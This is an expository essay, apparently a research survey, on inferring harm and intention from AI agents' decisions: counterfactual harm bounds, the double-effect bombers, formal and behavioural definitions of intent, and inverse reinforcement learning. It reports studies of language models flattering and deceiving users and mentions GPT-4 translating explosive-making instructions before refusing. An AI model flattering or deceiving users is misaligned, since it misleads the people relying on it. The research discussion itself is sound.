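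The proof goes wrong only at the end. It correctly reduces the harm gap to the probability that the baseline succeeds and the decision fails. It then takes the limits on that probability from Tian and Pearl's *Probabilities of Causation* (2000), but uses the decision's success rate, E1, where it needs the failure rate, 1 − E1. An appendix to the earlier paper on harm, also co-written by Jonathan Richens, has the correct upper limit. The preprint and the version in the proceedings of the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning contain the same mistake, and the correction is this report's own.

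The printed limits happen to be right for the medical system in the paper's main example, so checking the theorem on that example would not have revealed the problem. The system's treatments succeed 40% and 60% of the time, and both versions of the theorem give a range of 0 to 0.4 for the harm of choosing the better treatment.

The paper claims in its introduction that an observer provably cannot infer an AI system's perception of harm from its behaviour alone, but suggests in its discussion of Theorem 6 that an approximate inference is possible. The second description is accurate, because the harm gap is partially identified under the corrected limits.

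### Whose welfare counts

Bellot and colleagues define the harm gap using the agent's own utility as the measure of success. An agent that always takes the best option by its own model will choose d1 over d0 only if E1 is at least as large as E0. The lower limit, max(0, E0 − E1), is then zero. So no record of such an agent's decisions, however long, can prove that it expected its preferred decision to do any harm in this sense. If the agent ignores differences smaller than some margin, the lower limit can be positive, but it can't exceed the margin.

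An investigator can avoid this problem by measuring harm to someone else. Suppose that, in a certain group of applicants, 80% are solvent a year after the lender approves a loan and 55% are solvent a year after it refuses one. The lender cares only about its own returns, and it refuses these applicants because it can earn more elsewhere. If approval is the baseline, E0 is 0.8 and E1 is 0.55, so refusal harms between 25% and 45% of them. The applicants' solvency must be among the variables on which the lender is grounded, though the lender need not care about it. If it is, the lender must believe that at least a quarter of these applicants would stay solvent with the loan but not without it.

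This also helps with individual cases. Of every 100 applicants whom the lender refuses, 45 become insolvent, and at least 25 of those would have been solvent with a loan. If the lender used nothing beyond the recorded description, the probability that its refusal caused a particular applicant's insolvency is at least 25/45, or about 56%. A court applying a "more likely than not" standard could use that figure.

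The conclusion about what the lender believes is sensitive to errors in those beliefs. If the lender could be wrong by 10 percentage points about each solvency rate, it might believe that 70% stay solvent with a loan and 65% without one, and the minimum harm would fall from 25% to 5%. Even a large minimum shows only that the lender foresaw the harm, not that it intended to cause it.

### What narrows the range

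Recording more about each case can lower the upper limit on the share of people harmed. In the medical system's original environment, 40% of patients have high blood pressure, and treatment 1 cures all of them, so choosing it over treatment 0 cannot harm them. Each treatment cures a third of the other 60%, so the choice can harm at most a third of that group. If doctors measure blood pressure before treatment, the upper limit for the whole population therefore falls to 0.2, from 0.4 when the analyst looks only at overall success rates.

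An analyst can also assume monotonicity, which rules out one direction of effect. Assuming that a drug never hurts anybody makes h zero, but it also assumes the answer to the question. A trial can refute this assumption by showing that the drug does worse than the baseline on average, but it cannot confirm it. Assuming instead that a decision never helps anybody makes h equal to E0 − E1. In the loan example, the harm would then be exactly 25%, but this would mean that no applicant is solvent only because the lender refused him, which is hard to believe if some loans ruin borrowers.

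Records of what people chose for themselves are a better source of information, because people often know things about their condition that a trial does not measure. Tian and Pearl show how to combine such records with a trial. Suppose that outside the trial, half the patients choose the new drug and 90% of them recover, while the other half choose the old drug and 80% of them recover. The table combines this with the trial's overall success rates of 70% and 50%. Each italic figure makes the average of its column match the trial.

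| Patients who choose | Recovery on the new drug | Recovery on the old drug | Share harmed by the new drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| The new drug | 0.9 | *0.2* | 0 to 0.1 |
| The old drug | *0.5* | 0.8 | 0.3 to 0.5 |
| Average | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.15 to 0.3 |

The trial alone could not show that the new drug harms anybody. Adding the record of choices proves that the drug would harm at least 15% of patients if everyone took it, even though it is better on average. *Personalized Decision Making* (Mueller and Pearl, 2023) applies this method to an invented drug that appears to help men and women equally in a trial. The choice records in that example show that the drug harms some of the men and none of the women.

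If people's choices had nothing to do with how they would respond, the rows would be identical and the range would stay at 0 to 0.3. For the same reason, an agent's own choices usually don't narrow the range. In Bellot and colleagues' framework, the agent decides using only the recorded context, so its decisions add no information about the patients beyond that context. The extra information has to come from people who knew something the record leaves out. To narrow the range for the agent's harm gap as well as for the true rate of harm, the agent must also be grounded in what happened when those people chose.

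### Should harm guide decisions?

Richens and colleagues propose that an AI agent should maximise its expected utility minus λ times the expected counterfactual harm, where λ sets how strongly it avoids harm. They illustrate this with a statistical model of randomised trial data on the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole. In the model, a dose slightly lower than the one that reduces symptoms most cuts the expected harm by 90% and the treatment's effect by only 2%. These figures depend on the assumption that each patient has their own response coefficients, which stay the same from one dose to another.

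They also prove that no objective based only on contexts, actions and outcomes can reliably replace counterfactual reasoning. Under mild conditions, some change in how outcomes arise will lead an agent with such an objective to choose a needlessly harmful action, even if it retrains after the change. An action is needlessly harmful if another action would do at least as well on average with less harm. The proof uses a change that alters how many people an action harms but leaves every success rate the same. Outcome data could not reveal this change even to an agent that reasons about harm, so that agent would have to get its causal model from another source.

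In *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals* (2023), the statisticians Philip Dawid and Stephen Senn object to any use of these quantities in medicine. They argue that a doctor should compare the expected outcomes of each available treatment for patients like the one she is treating. Aaron Sarvet and Mats Stensrud have also criticised using counterfactual harm to guide treatment.

The two drugs show why this objection is serious. Suppose a doctor sets λ to 1. If the new drug harms nobody, its score is 0.7, which beats the old drug's 0.5, so she prescribes it. If it harms 30% of patients, its score falls to 0.4 and she prescribes the old drug. Where recovery means survival, that choice leads to 20 more deaths per hundred patients. She cannot tell from the trial which case she is in, so whether those patients survive depends on what she assumes about the harm.

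A defender of counterfactual harm can reply by pointing to the mild and harsh treatments, which have the same survival rate. Preferring the mild one doesn't lead to more deaths, and most people would want their doctor to prefer it. But the preference depends on knowing how the treatments work, because a trial would give both the same range of harm, from 0 to 0.2. When the full causal model is unknown, Richens and colleagues suggest penalising the upper limit of the harm. This guarantees that the agent is cautious enough, but the upper limit is 0.2 for both treatments, so the agent would again be indifferent between them.

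Mueller and Pearl's method is a stronger reply, because it uses data to find harm that a trial misses. Even so, a doctor may not need to calculate the harm. In the example with free choices, patients who prefer the old drug have an 80% chance of recovery on it and a 50% chance on the new one. The doctor can treat their preference as another fact about them and give all patients the drug they would choose, for a recovery rate of 85%. This requires only the expected outcome of each drug for each kind of patient, as Dawid and Senn recommend.

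The objection is weaker when an investigator is judging a past decision, because the question is no longer which treatment to choose. An applicant who asks whether a refusal ruined him wants to know what would have happened without it. The answer is still hard to test, which is a reason to report the whole range of possible answers and the assumptions behind any narrower range.

### Causing harm without making a difference

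Suppose a bank's software refuses a loan that an applicant needed, but a manager would have refused it if the software had approved it. The applicant would have been no better off without the software's refusal, so on the counterfactual account the software did not harm him, though many people would say it did.

In *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022), Beckers, Chockler and Halpern instead define harm in terms of causation. As Richens and colleagues summarise the definition, an action harms a person if it causes an outcome that leaves her below some default level of utility, and a different action could have led to a better outcome. To test for causation, an analyst may hold other facts fixed as they actually were, including the fact that the manager did not step in. Approval by the software would then have led to a loan, so the software caused the outcome and harmed the applicant, provided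 he ended up below the default level.

Richens and colleagues reply that causing a bad outcome is necessary for harm but not sufficient, and that the definition counts some harmless actions as harmful. They handle cases like the bank's by measuring only an action's direct effect, which excludes its effect on what other people do. They also doubt that a single formula can cover every case. In one of their examples, a thief takes $1 from a man, which prevents another thief from taking $2. In another, someone shoots a captive to spare him death by torture. The two cases have the same causal structure, but people tend to think that the thief harmed her victim and that the shooter did not. Richens and colleagues use the direct effect for the theft and the total effect for the shooting. This fits both intuitions, but the analyst has to choose which effect to use, and this is another choice that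 the data don't determine.

In an appendix, Bellot and colleagues adapt the causal account to an agent's beliefs. Their formula gives the probability, according to the agent, that the other decision would have turned out badly for someone who received the baseline decision and had a good outcome. It contains no default level of utility and holds no other facts fixed. Because the agent decides using only the recorded context, people who received the baseline are typical of everyone in that context, and the formula equals the harm gap divided by E0. For the two drugs it ranges from 0 to 0.6. By this formula, the software's refusal would also involve no harm, since the applicant would never have received the loan.

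## Two bombers and the counterfactual test of intention

An agent that expects its decision to harm people may be acting in order to harm them, or may only accept the harm as a side effect of pursuing something else. Philosophers usually illustrate the difference with two bomber pilots. Each drops the same bombs on the same town, where houses surround a munitions factory, and each knows that the raid will destroy the factory and kill civilians. The terror bomber needs the deaths because they will demoralise the enemy and end the war. The strategic bomber foresees the deaths but needs only to destroy the factory, because the enemy cannot fight without munitions. According to The Information Philosopher's *Double Effect*, Michael Bratman gave the pair its familiar form, drawing on earlier cases from Elizabeth Anscombe and Jonathan Bennett.

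The two pilots differ in the outcome each is trying to achieve. But they expect the same deaths, so the harm gap is the same for both. If every town in the war has houses around its factory, their flight records will be the same too. Their feelings may not distinguish them either, since a strategic bomber can enjoy the thought of dead civilians and a terror bomber can grieve for them.

The doctrine of double effect gives this difference moral weight. The traditional form, which goes back at least to Thomas Aquinas, permits an action with a bad effect if the end is good, the means are not wrong in themselves, the agent does not intend the bad effect, and the good is in proportion to the harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* also describes a less absolute form, in which a reason that justifies causing a harm as a side effect may not justify causing it as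 a means to the same end. Applying either form requires a way to tell what an agent intends.

### Taking the harm away

One way to test for intention is to check whether the agent would still act if it believed the harm would not follow. Suppose victory has a utility of 10 for each pilot and flying the raid has a utility of −1, so a successful raid is worth 9 in total and staying home is worth 0. If each pilot learns that the civilians have deep shelters and will all survive, the terror bomber stays home, because his raid can no longer bring victory and flying would leave him at −1. The strategic bomber still flies, because his raid is still worth 9.

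The example includes the shelters so that, under the new belief, nobody dies but the bombs still destroy the factory. If the strategic bomber heard only that nobody in the town would die, he might conclude that his bombs were duds, and then he would stay home as well.

Bennett (1980), in *Morality and Consequences*, objected that the terror bomber needs the civilians only to seem dead until the enemy surrenders. If he believed that his victims would lie lifeless for the rest of the war and then get up unhurt, he would still bomb them. By the counterfactual test, he only foresees their deaths, so double effect cannot condemn him for intending them. The same argument applies to almost any harm that somebody uses as a means.

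Philippa Foot had already described an extreme case. Some explorers are trapped in a cave because a large man is stuck in its mouth, and they blow him up with dynamite. It would be absurd for them to claim that they intended only to clear the opening. Some harms seem too close to what an agent aims at for the agent to call them unintended, but it is hard to say how close is too close. William FitzPatrick has proposed a criterion based on the difference between causing a harm and constituting it. Given how bodies work, blowing the man to pieces constitutes his death rather than causing it, so the explorers cannot intend the one and merely foresee the other. The strategic bomber's victims die as a result of the raid, but their deaths are not part of what a factory's destruction consists in.

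Warren Quinn gave up the claim that the terror bomber must intend the deaths. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes his remark that in some cases the doctrine counts against, the agent arguably intends neither the harm nor anything causally very close to it. Quinn asks instead whether the agent wants the victims to be involved in something that serves his purpose. The terror bomber needs the civilians to be there when the bombs fall, while the strategic bomber's plan would work just as well if the houses were empty. This answers Bennett, but an investigator who follows Quinn looks for the use of people as a means, which is not quite the same as an intention to harm them.

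### Watching how the agent plans

In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), Bratman describes three ways an intention shapes the rest of an agent's planning. The terror bomber has to work out how to kill civilians, so he finds out when they are at home and which bombs will get through their roofs. He also rejects plans that would interfere. If moving troops would be useful but would prompt the enemy to evacuate the town, he leaves them where they are. Finally, he adjusts his plan when circumstances change, so if the civilians move to the next town, he changes his target. The strategic bomber has no reason to do any of this.

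An investigator can look for the same signs in a lender. When a group's incomes rise, a lender that has used an income requirement to keep the group out will look for another requirement, while a lender that wants only to be repaid will start approving applicants from the group.

These marks show up in planning over time, so they are little help with a single decision. They can also be misread, because a pilot who wants to spare civilians will find out where they are too, and will change his route when they move.

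### Guaranteeing the harm

The formal definitions reverse the first test, so intention depends on what the agent would do if the harm were going to happen anyway. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, start from the agent's own probabilities over causal models and its own utilities. Roughly, an agent that takes action *a* intends to affect an outcome if some alternative would be at least as good as *a* when the outcome is guaranteed to be what *a* would have made it.

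| Guaranteed outcome | Terror bomber: fly, stay home | Strategic bomber: fly, stay home |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9, 0 | 9, 0 |
| Civilian deaths | 9, 10 | 9, 0 |
| Destruction of the factory | 9, 0 | 9, 10 |

If the deaths are certain whether or not he flies, the terror bomber prefers to stay home, by 10 to 9, because the enemy will be demoralised anyway. The strategic bomber still prefers to fly, by 9 to 0. If the destruction of the factory is guaranteed instead, the terror bomber flies and the strategic bomber stays home. The terror bomber therefore intends the deaths, and the strategic bomber intends the destruction of the factory.

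This simple version fails when an agent has several reasons. In one of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's examples, Louis plants a bomb where Rufus and Sibella are having lunch, and each death is worth 50 to him. If Rufus were going to die anyway, Louis would still plant the bomb to kill Sibella, and the reverse is also true. Testing one death at a time would show that he intended neither. The full definition therefore allows an outcome O to belong to a larger set of outcomes, O′. The agent intends to affect O by doing a if, for some alternative a′,

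E[u(a)] ≤ E[u(a′, with O′ fixed as under a)],

and no smaller part of O′ is enough to make this true. Here u is the agent's utility and E is an average over its own beliefs. Fixing both deaths removes Louis's reason to plant the bomb, and fixing only one does not, so he intends both. A lender can have two sufficient reasons as well, such as avoiding losses and keeping a group out. If an investigator takes away one reason and the lender still refuses, the investigator has not shown that this reason was absent.

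The requirement that O′ be as small as possible excludes most side effects, including some welcome ones. Suppose the strategic bomber enjoys civilian deaths and values them at 0.5, so flying is now worth 9.5. If the factory were certain to be destroyed anyway, staying home would be worth 10, so the factory alone explains the raid and he does not intend the deaths. If he valued the deaths at 2, flying would be worth 11, and staying home would be better only if both outcomes were certain. He would then intend the deaths as well. He intends them if they are worth more to him than 1, the cost of the raid, because he would then have flown for them alone.

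The same requirement can exclude something the agent plainly wants. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a student who studies to get good grades, which will get her a job. Studying lowers her utility by 1, and the grades and the job each raise it by 10. If the grades were guaranteed, the job would be too, so the grades alone account for her studying and she does not count as intending to get the job. They can get the expected result only by adding another variable, her sense of accomplishment.

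### What the analyst chooses

The definition depends on a reference set, the alternatives the analyst compares the action with. Daniel, a philanthropist who values schools and clinics equally, can fund a programme that supports five schools and four clinics, or one that supports two schools and five clinics. Each programme has an overhead of 1. He chooses the first, which is worth 8 in total. If the five schools were guaranteed, the second programme would be worth 9, so compared with that programme he intends only the schools. Compared with doing nothing, he intends both the schools and the clinics. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner prefer doing nothing as the reference here, but acknowledge that people can disagree about this kind of choice, as they can about the baseline for harm.

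Whether Bennett's objection succeeds also depends on the choice of variables. Suppose that in the terror bomber's own model the bombs cause deaths, the deaths cause the enemy to see dead civilians, and this sight causes surrender. If the deaths were guaranteed anyway, surrender would follow and he would have no reason to fly. By this test he intends the deaths, even though a convincing sham would have served him equally well. Removing the harm therefore gives a different verdict from guaranteeing it. Bennett could respond with a finer model, in which the bombs make bodies lifeless, and lifelessness separately causes the enemy's surrender and the victims' permanent death. Guaranteeing only the permanent death would not bring about surrender, so the bomber would still have reason to fly, and by the same test he no longer intends that death.

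Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner find the same sensitivity in a version of the trolley problem. A runaway trolley is heading for five people, and an agent can divert it onto a loop of track, where it will hit one man and stop before it reaches the five. If the model has separate variables for the trolley hitting the man and for his death, the agent intends to hit him but not to kill him. If one variable covers both, the agent intends his death. They consider the single variable appropriate for someone who cannot imagine hitting the man without killing him. FitzPatrick's criterion would support a similar rule. Nobody can make a person permanently dead without making the body lifeless, which is a reason not to treat the two as variables that an experimenter could set independently.

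### An intention that shows in behaviour

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) refines the definition so that it picks out particular outcomes. Suppose a patient will die without surgery and has a small chance of surviving with it. A robotic surgeon operates, and the patient dies. The surgeon acted to affect whether the patient lived, but it intended survival, not death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner handle such cases by requiring the intended result to be the best one the agent considers possible.

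Ward and colleagues give an example where Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition goes wrong. An algorithm chooses videos to keep people watching. It scores highest when a user falls asleep with the app running, but it cannot influence whether that happens. Under the definition, the algorithm intends the user to "watch" by falling asleep, and does not intend the ordinary viewing for which it chose the video. Ward and colleagues avoid this by fixing an outcome only in the circumstances where the agent's choice brings it about. They prove that if an agent intentionally causes an outcome in their sense, its decision is an actual cause of that outcome in its own causal model. An agent therefore cannot intentionally cause something it believes it cannot influence.

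Beliefs matter for the same reason. In an old philosophical example, a man who plans to murder his uncle is so nervous on the way that he runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. The man wanted his uncle dead and caused his death, but he did not run over the pedestrian in order to kill his uncle.

An investigator usually cannot inspect an agent's model, so Ward and colleagues add a behavioural definition. The investigator fixes an outcome in the real environment and watches whether the agent changes its policy (its rule for choosing actions). If the policy changes, the agent intended the outcome, provided, as before, that nothing smaller would have been enough. The investigator does not need to know the agent's utility, which Bellot and colleagues' framework takes as given.

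Ward and colleagues prove that the behavioural definition agrees with the one based on the agent's own model under two assumptions. First, the agent chooses a policy with the highest expected utility after every intervention on its environment. Second, it departs from the alternative policy only if doing so gives strictly higher expected utility. If such an agent stops bombing once the deaths are certain, staying home must have become at least as good, which is the condition for intending the deaths. Conversely, an optimal agent must switch if staying home becomes strictly better, and the second assumption makes it switch if the two options tie.

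They also show that an agent can intend an outcome only if arrows in the causal diagram lead from its decision to the outcome and from there to something it values. For every diagram with such a path, there are some equations under which the agent intends the outcome. A diagram alone can therefore rule out intent but can't establish it. For example, it rules out that the strategic bomber intends the deaths if no arrow leads from them to anything he values.

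The behavioural definition counts any change of policy, which can mislead. Suppose a third pilot hates killing civilians. A large bomb is certain to win the war but would kill fifty people, which he counts as a loss of 5, so using it is worth 10 − 1 − 5 = 4. A small bomb wins with probability 0.8 and kills ten, a loss of 1, so it is worth 8 − 1 − 1 = 6, and he uses it. If exactly ten people were going to die whatever he did, the large bomb would be worth 8 and he would switch to it. Under the behavioural definition, he therefore intended the ten deaths, although he intended only that no more than ten people should die. An investigator can avoid this mistake by comparing the small bomb only with staying home. With the ten deaths fixed, the small bomb would still be worth 6 and staying home would be worth −1, so he would not change his choice.

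All these definitions concern direct intent, which requires the agent to want the outcome as an end or a means, but the law sometimes counts other outcomes as intended. The appendix to *The Reasons that Agents Act* summarises Hal Ashton's requirements for a legal definition of intent suited to algorithms. One is that side effects can be indirectly intended, as when someone blows up a plane to collect the insurance on it and kills the passengers. By that standard, a strategic bomber who was certain that civilians would die may have intended their deaths too.

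### Tests on a game-playing agent and a language model

Ward and colleagues apply the behavioural definition to earlier experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs past obstacles to reach a coin. The coin is normally at the right-hand end of the level, so an agent that wants the coin and an agent that wants to reach the end behave identically, just as the two bombers do. Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on these levels by reinforcement learning and then moved the coin. When they placed it directly in front of the agent, the agent carried on to the end. It therefore did not intend to get the coin, or at least getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for its behaviour. Agents trained with coins in many different places changed course for the coin, so they intended to get it. Strictly, the definition requires checking every set of outcomes that includes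 getting the coin, which Ward and colleagues consider infeasible.

They also tried the test on GPT-4, a language model OpenAI released in 2023, by adding a sentence to a prompt to make some outcome certain. When a user who feared a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, the model told the user to call for emergency help and not to self-treat. When the user added that an ambulance was already on the way, the model recommended an aspirin for anyone not allergic to it. Ward and colleagues take this as evidence that the model intended the user to seek medical help.

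In another demonstration, they instructed GPT-4 to make the user say "banana". It hinted at a yellow fruit until the user said the word, and kept hinting if the user said "apple" instead. When they told it that the user would only say "banana" after saying "monkey", it first worked towards "monkey" and then moved on to "banana", as expected if it intended the intermediate step.

The definition worked less well in the last demonstration. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make C-4. Applied naively, the definition implies that the model had intended to teach the user how to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that it may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive. Alternatively, the added sentence may have led it to put more weight on avoiding harm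 and less on being helpful. Under either explanation, the sentence did more than establish that the user would know how to make C-4 anyway, so the change in behaviour does not reveal what the model had intended.

The demonstrations used a handful of dialogues, and Ward and colleagues judged for themselves whether the meaning of a reply had changed. They do not report how often GPT-4 would have given the same replies, so the demonstrations illustrate the method more than they measure the model's intentions.

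### What the test needs

An investigator can guarantee one outcome without the other only in an environment where they can occur separately. Sometimes the agent itself can choose one without the other. During the Second World War, British orders for bombing German cities specified built-up areas as the aiming points, not the dockyards or aircraft factories. Choosing to bomb houses when factories were available is much stronger evidence of intention than hitting both with one bomb.

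The agent also has to believe the guarantee. Suppose the terror bomber hears that another squadron will kill the civilians anyway, and he assigns this report probability p. Staying home is then worth 10p and flying is still worth 9, so he stays home only if p is at least 0.9. The less an agent loses by taking the harmful action, the more convincing the guarantee has to be. If flying reduced the bomber's payoff by only 0.1, he would have to be 99% sure. A pilot who flies despite the report may therefore be a strategic bomber or a terror bomber who doubts it.

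A lender could be tested in a similar way. Suppose a public body promises to cover any loss on loans to members of a certain group. A lender that had refused them for fear of defaults, justified or not, now has no reason to refuse, while one that wants to keep them out will go on refusing. Continued refusals would not prove hostility, since the lender might doubt that the scheme would pay or dislike the paperwork. But if it starts to lend to them, and the promise changed nothing else, it had probably refused because it wanted to avoid losses.

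### A score for intentional behaviour

Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty*, propose a score that does not depend on the agent believing a guarantee. They assume that the investigator has the agent's policy and an accurate model of how each action changes the probabilities of what happens next. For an event such as a collision, let P be its probability under the agent's policy, and let Pmax and Pmin be the highest and lowest probabilities that any reasonable policy could achieve. Then

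intention quotient = (P − Pmin) / (Pmax − Pmin), and scope of agency = Pmax − Pmin.

The quotient is 1 if the agent does everything it can to bring the event about, and 0 if it does everything it can to prevent it. The scope measures how much control the agent has. Over a sequence of moments, the quotient is averaged, with more weight on the moments when the agent had more control.

Their case study is a simulated car that hits a pedestrian on a slippery road, with a parked truck blocking the view. They treat a quotient of at least 0.75 as evidence of intentional behaviour and one of at most 0.25 as evidence against it, provided the scope is at least 0.5. In the original accident the quotient was 0.73 but the scope was only 0.18, so they could not draw a conclusion. They then generated similar scenarios by varying the ice, the pedestrian's caution and the visibility. With 21 scenarios, the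 average quotient was 0.84 and the scope reached 0.50, which they count as evidence that the car meant to hit the pedestrian. A second car had a quotient of 0.14, and the result for a third was still inconclusive after 100 scenarios, with a quotient of 0.53.

The score allows for imperfect agents and limited control, but it does not measure intention. If the bombers can only fly or stay home, flying maximises the probability of civilian deaths, so both pilots score 1. Similarly, a car that never brakes because it is set to minimise travel time could score as highly as one that is trying to hit pedestrians. Scenarios in which the fastest route avoids the pedestrian would help to distinguish the two cars. A low score is more informative, because an agent that has plenty of control but seldom acts in ways that would cause a collision is probably not trying to cause one. Cano Córdoba and colleagues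 accept that their evidence is incomplete, partly because they do not know what the agent believes. *Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025) presents the score as a tool for determining responsibility after an autonomous system has caused unintended harm.

### Does intention make an action wrong?

Some philosophers think double effect gives intention the wrong role. Judith Jarvis Thomson imagines a pilot who asks whether he may bomb a town that contains a munitions factory and a children's hospital. It would be very strange to tell him that the answer depends on his aim. He needs to know what the raid would achieve and how many children would die. T. M. Scanlon similarly distinguishes whether an action is permissible from how well the agent decided on it. On his view, killing civilians is wrong unless something such as the destruction of a military target justifies it. The terror bomber's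 aim reveals a fault in his reasoning but does not make the raid impermissible.

Defenders of double effect reply that a pilot who considers his intentions is choosing a plan, not inspecting his own mind. If he follows a plan to kill civilians, he will kill more of them if the first raid leaves the enemy's morale intact. Defenders also point to the common conviction that war can be permissible while terrorism generally is not, even when both kill civilians. An opponent of double effect must explain that conviction some other way. Scanlon can do so when a terror raid destroys no military target. His explanation is less satisfying when the two raids would have the same effects, because he then has to say that both are permissible or neither is.

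Intention seems to play some role in ordinary moral judgement. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner cite Fiery Cushman's finding that people judge how wrong an action is largely by the agent's state of mind, but also consider what the agent caused when they decide on punishment.

The dispute matters for discrimination too. Suppose an applicant was likely to default, but a hostile lender refused him only to keep his group out. If Thomson is right, the refusal may have been permissible because there was a good reason for it, although the lender deserves blame for acting on a different one. Someone who thinks the refusal itself was wrong, but would have been permissible from a lender worried about default, is treating intention as part of what makes an action permissible.

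## Inferring goals and beliefs together from the same choices

Most of the results so far assume that an observer knows what the agent wants or can experiment on it freely. In a dispute about a lender's refusals, the observer usually knows neither the lender's goals nor its beliefs, and has to infer both from the same decisions. A well-designed experiment can reveal a good deal about both if the lender reliably does what is best according to its own model. Without that assumption, the decisions are compatible with any goal.

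### Many rewards for one pattern of behaviour

Reinforcement learning starts with a reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each situation, and searches for behaviour that earns as much reward as possible. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward function from observed behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, count a 2000 paper by Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell among the first on the subject. The early methods chose the reward function under which the observed behaviour earned more than the alternatives by the largest margin. They needed some such rule because a reward of zero everywhere makes all actions equally good and therefore fits any behaviour.

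More data may not help, because several rewards often fit equally well even with infinite data, as Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) point out in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. They classify sources of data by their invariances, meaning the changes to a reward that would leave the data the same. Doubling every reward is one such change, and moving a reward in time can be another. Suppose a bank pays its officers £100 for each repaid loan. It could instead pay £100 on approval and take the money back if the borrower defaults. Officers would earn the same amount under either scheme, so those who don't mind when they are paid would make the same decisions.

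That ambiguity is harmless to anyone who only wants to predict the officers' decisions. An ambiguity between caution and hostility matters more, because the two can lead to different decisions when circumstances change. Observing the agent in other environments can help distinguish them. With the two bombers, for example, it would help to observe a town whose factory was far from its houses. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a result that optimal behaviour across every possible set of dynamics determines the reward, apart from its scale and zero point. The result depends on the behaviour being optimal.

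### The lender that does the opposite of what it wants

Armstrong and Mindermann drop the assumption that an agent chooses optimally. They describe an agent by a reward and a planner, which turns the reward into behaviour and includes all the agent's biases and mistakes. The table gives three explanations for why a hypothetical loan officer refuses every applicant from a certain group.

| Explanation | Value of approving | Value of refusing | How the officer chooses |
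|---|---|---|---|
| Rational, and wants to refuse | 0 | 1 | Takes the option with the higher value |
| Perverse, and wants to approve | 0 | −1 | Takes the option with the lower value |
| No goal | 0 | 0 | Refuses whatever the values are |

All three officers refuse. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any reward fits any behaviour by noting that there is always a planner that produces that behaviour regardless of the reward.

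Experiments can't separate the rational officer from a perverse one whose rewards all have the opposite sign and who always chooses the option with the lowest value. The two behave identically in every environment. If a public body promised to cover losses on loans to the group, for example, both would respond in the same way.

Preferring the simplest explanation does little to separate the three explanations in the table, because they are all about equally simple. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of something. Any reward and planner that fit the behaviour contain enough information to generate it, so no explanation can be much simpler than the behaviour. A programmer who has a description of the behaviour can construct each of the three explanations with a few extra lines of code,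 so they are all close to that minimum.

A more sensible explanation might be that the officer wants loans repaid, but overreacts to recent defaults and gets careless late in the day. This explanation is longer because it also specifies which of his decisions are mistakes. The opposite explanation, that he wants defaults and is bad at getting them, is about as long. So a preference for simplicity favours the empty explanations over the sensible one, and gives no reason to choose between the sensible one and its opposite.

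This part of the argument is not fully formal. The length of a program depends on the programming language, and someone could invent a language in which the sensible explanation takes one character. Armstrong and Mindermann restrict their claim to "reasonable" languages, and acknowledge that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable.

Partial versions of the problem are common, even though nobody seriously suspects a loan officer of being perverse about everything. Suppose an officer says he wants to treat everyone alike, but his quick judgements go against one group. He may have a hostile goal and pursue it well, or he may have a fair goal and a bias that gets in its way. People make judgements like this about each other all the time and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share what they call normative assumptions, about which goals are likely and which choices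 count as errors. Those assumptions can't come from observing behaviour alone, a limit the two researchers compare to David Hume's claim that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is.

Ordinary methods build in an assumption of this kind, most commonly that the agent is noisily rational. This means it chooses each option with a probability proportional to e^(βu), where u is the option's value and β measures how reliably the agent picks the better one. If an officer refuses 90% of the time, β times the difference in value between refusing and approving must equal ln 9, or about 2.2. The difference could be 2.2 with a β of 1, or 0.22 with a β of 10. He could also prefer approving by 2.2 and have a β of −1, which is excluded only because the analyst requires β to be positive. If his mistakes are systematic, the analyst will interpret them as preferences, so an officer who always underestimates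 self-employed people will seem to dislike them.

### When a false belief looks like a bad goal

The same refusals could also come from a false belief, if the officer underestimates the group. Researchers who study bail judges face a similar problem in separating a taste for detaining a group from a mistaken belief about its risk. An agent's own decisions can also keep such a belief from being corrected. *Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) adapts a framework from economics in which an agent acts, fits the best available world model to the resulting data, and then does what is best according to that model. Behaviour is stable if it produces data that support a model under which the same behaviour is still best. For example, a lender that refuses a whole group because it expects defaults is stable in this sense, since it never sees the group repay.

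Xu and colleagues use the framework to explain why language models flatter users and sometimes deceive them. They argue that a model that agrees with a mistaken user may be acting optimally under a world model that confuses approval with accuracy. They report that experiments on six families of language models match the behaviour their theory predicts. But the match does not show that the flattery comes from a false belief, because a system that could distinguish approval from accuracy, and whose goal was approval, might give the same answers. Xu and colleagues specify the goal and let the beliefs vary, but another analyst could do the reverse.

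An unknown goal also weakens the limits on a grounded agent, as it did when the medical system pursued its own notion of health. Bellot and colleagues assume only that when a patient with a given blood pressure really recovers, this notion also registers success with probability at least α. Once the second drug has raised everyone's blood pressure, the smallest possible advantage of a treatment over its rival, by the system's own lights, is

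α × P(high blood pressure and recovery under that treatment) − 1.

Patients who naturally have high blood pressure and recover make up 40% of the total under treatment 1 and 20% under treatment 0. These shares give the earlier minimums of −0.64 and −0.82 when α is 0.9, and −1 for both treatments when α is 0.

When the observer knew the real goal, the minimum for treatment 1 was −0.4. The 10% mismatch explains little of the drop to −0.64, because the formula gives −0.6 even when α is 1. The assumption covers only patients who recover, so the system could count every failure of treatment 0 as a success. If it also had to count at least 90% of real failures as failures, the same worst-case reasoning would give −0.46. A developer who wants to predict such a system should therefore check what it treats as failure as well as what it treats as success.

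### Finding the point where a decision changes

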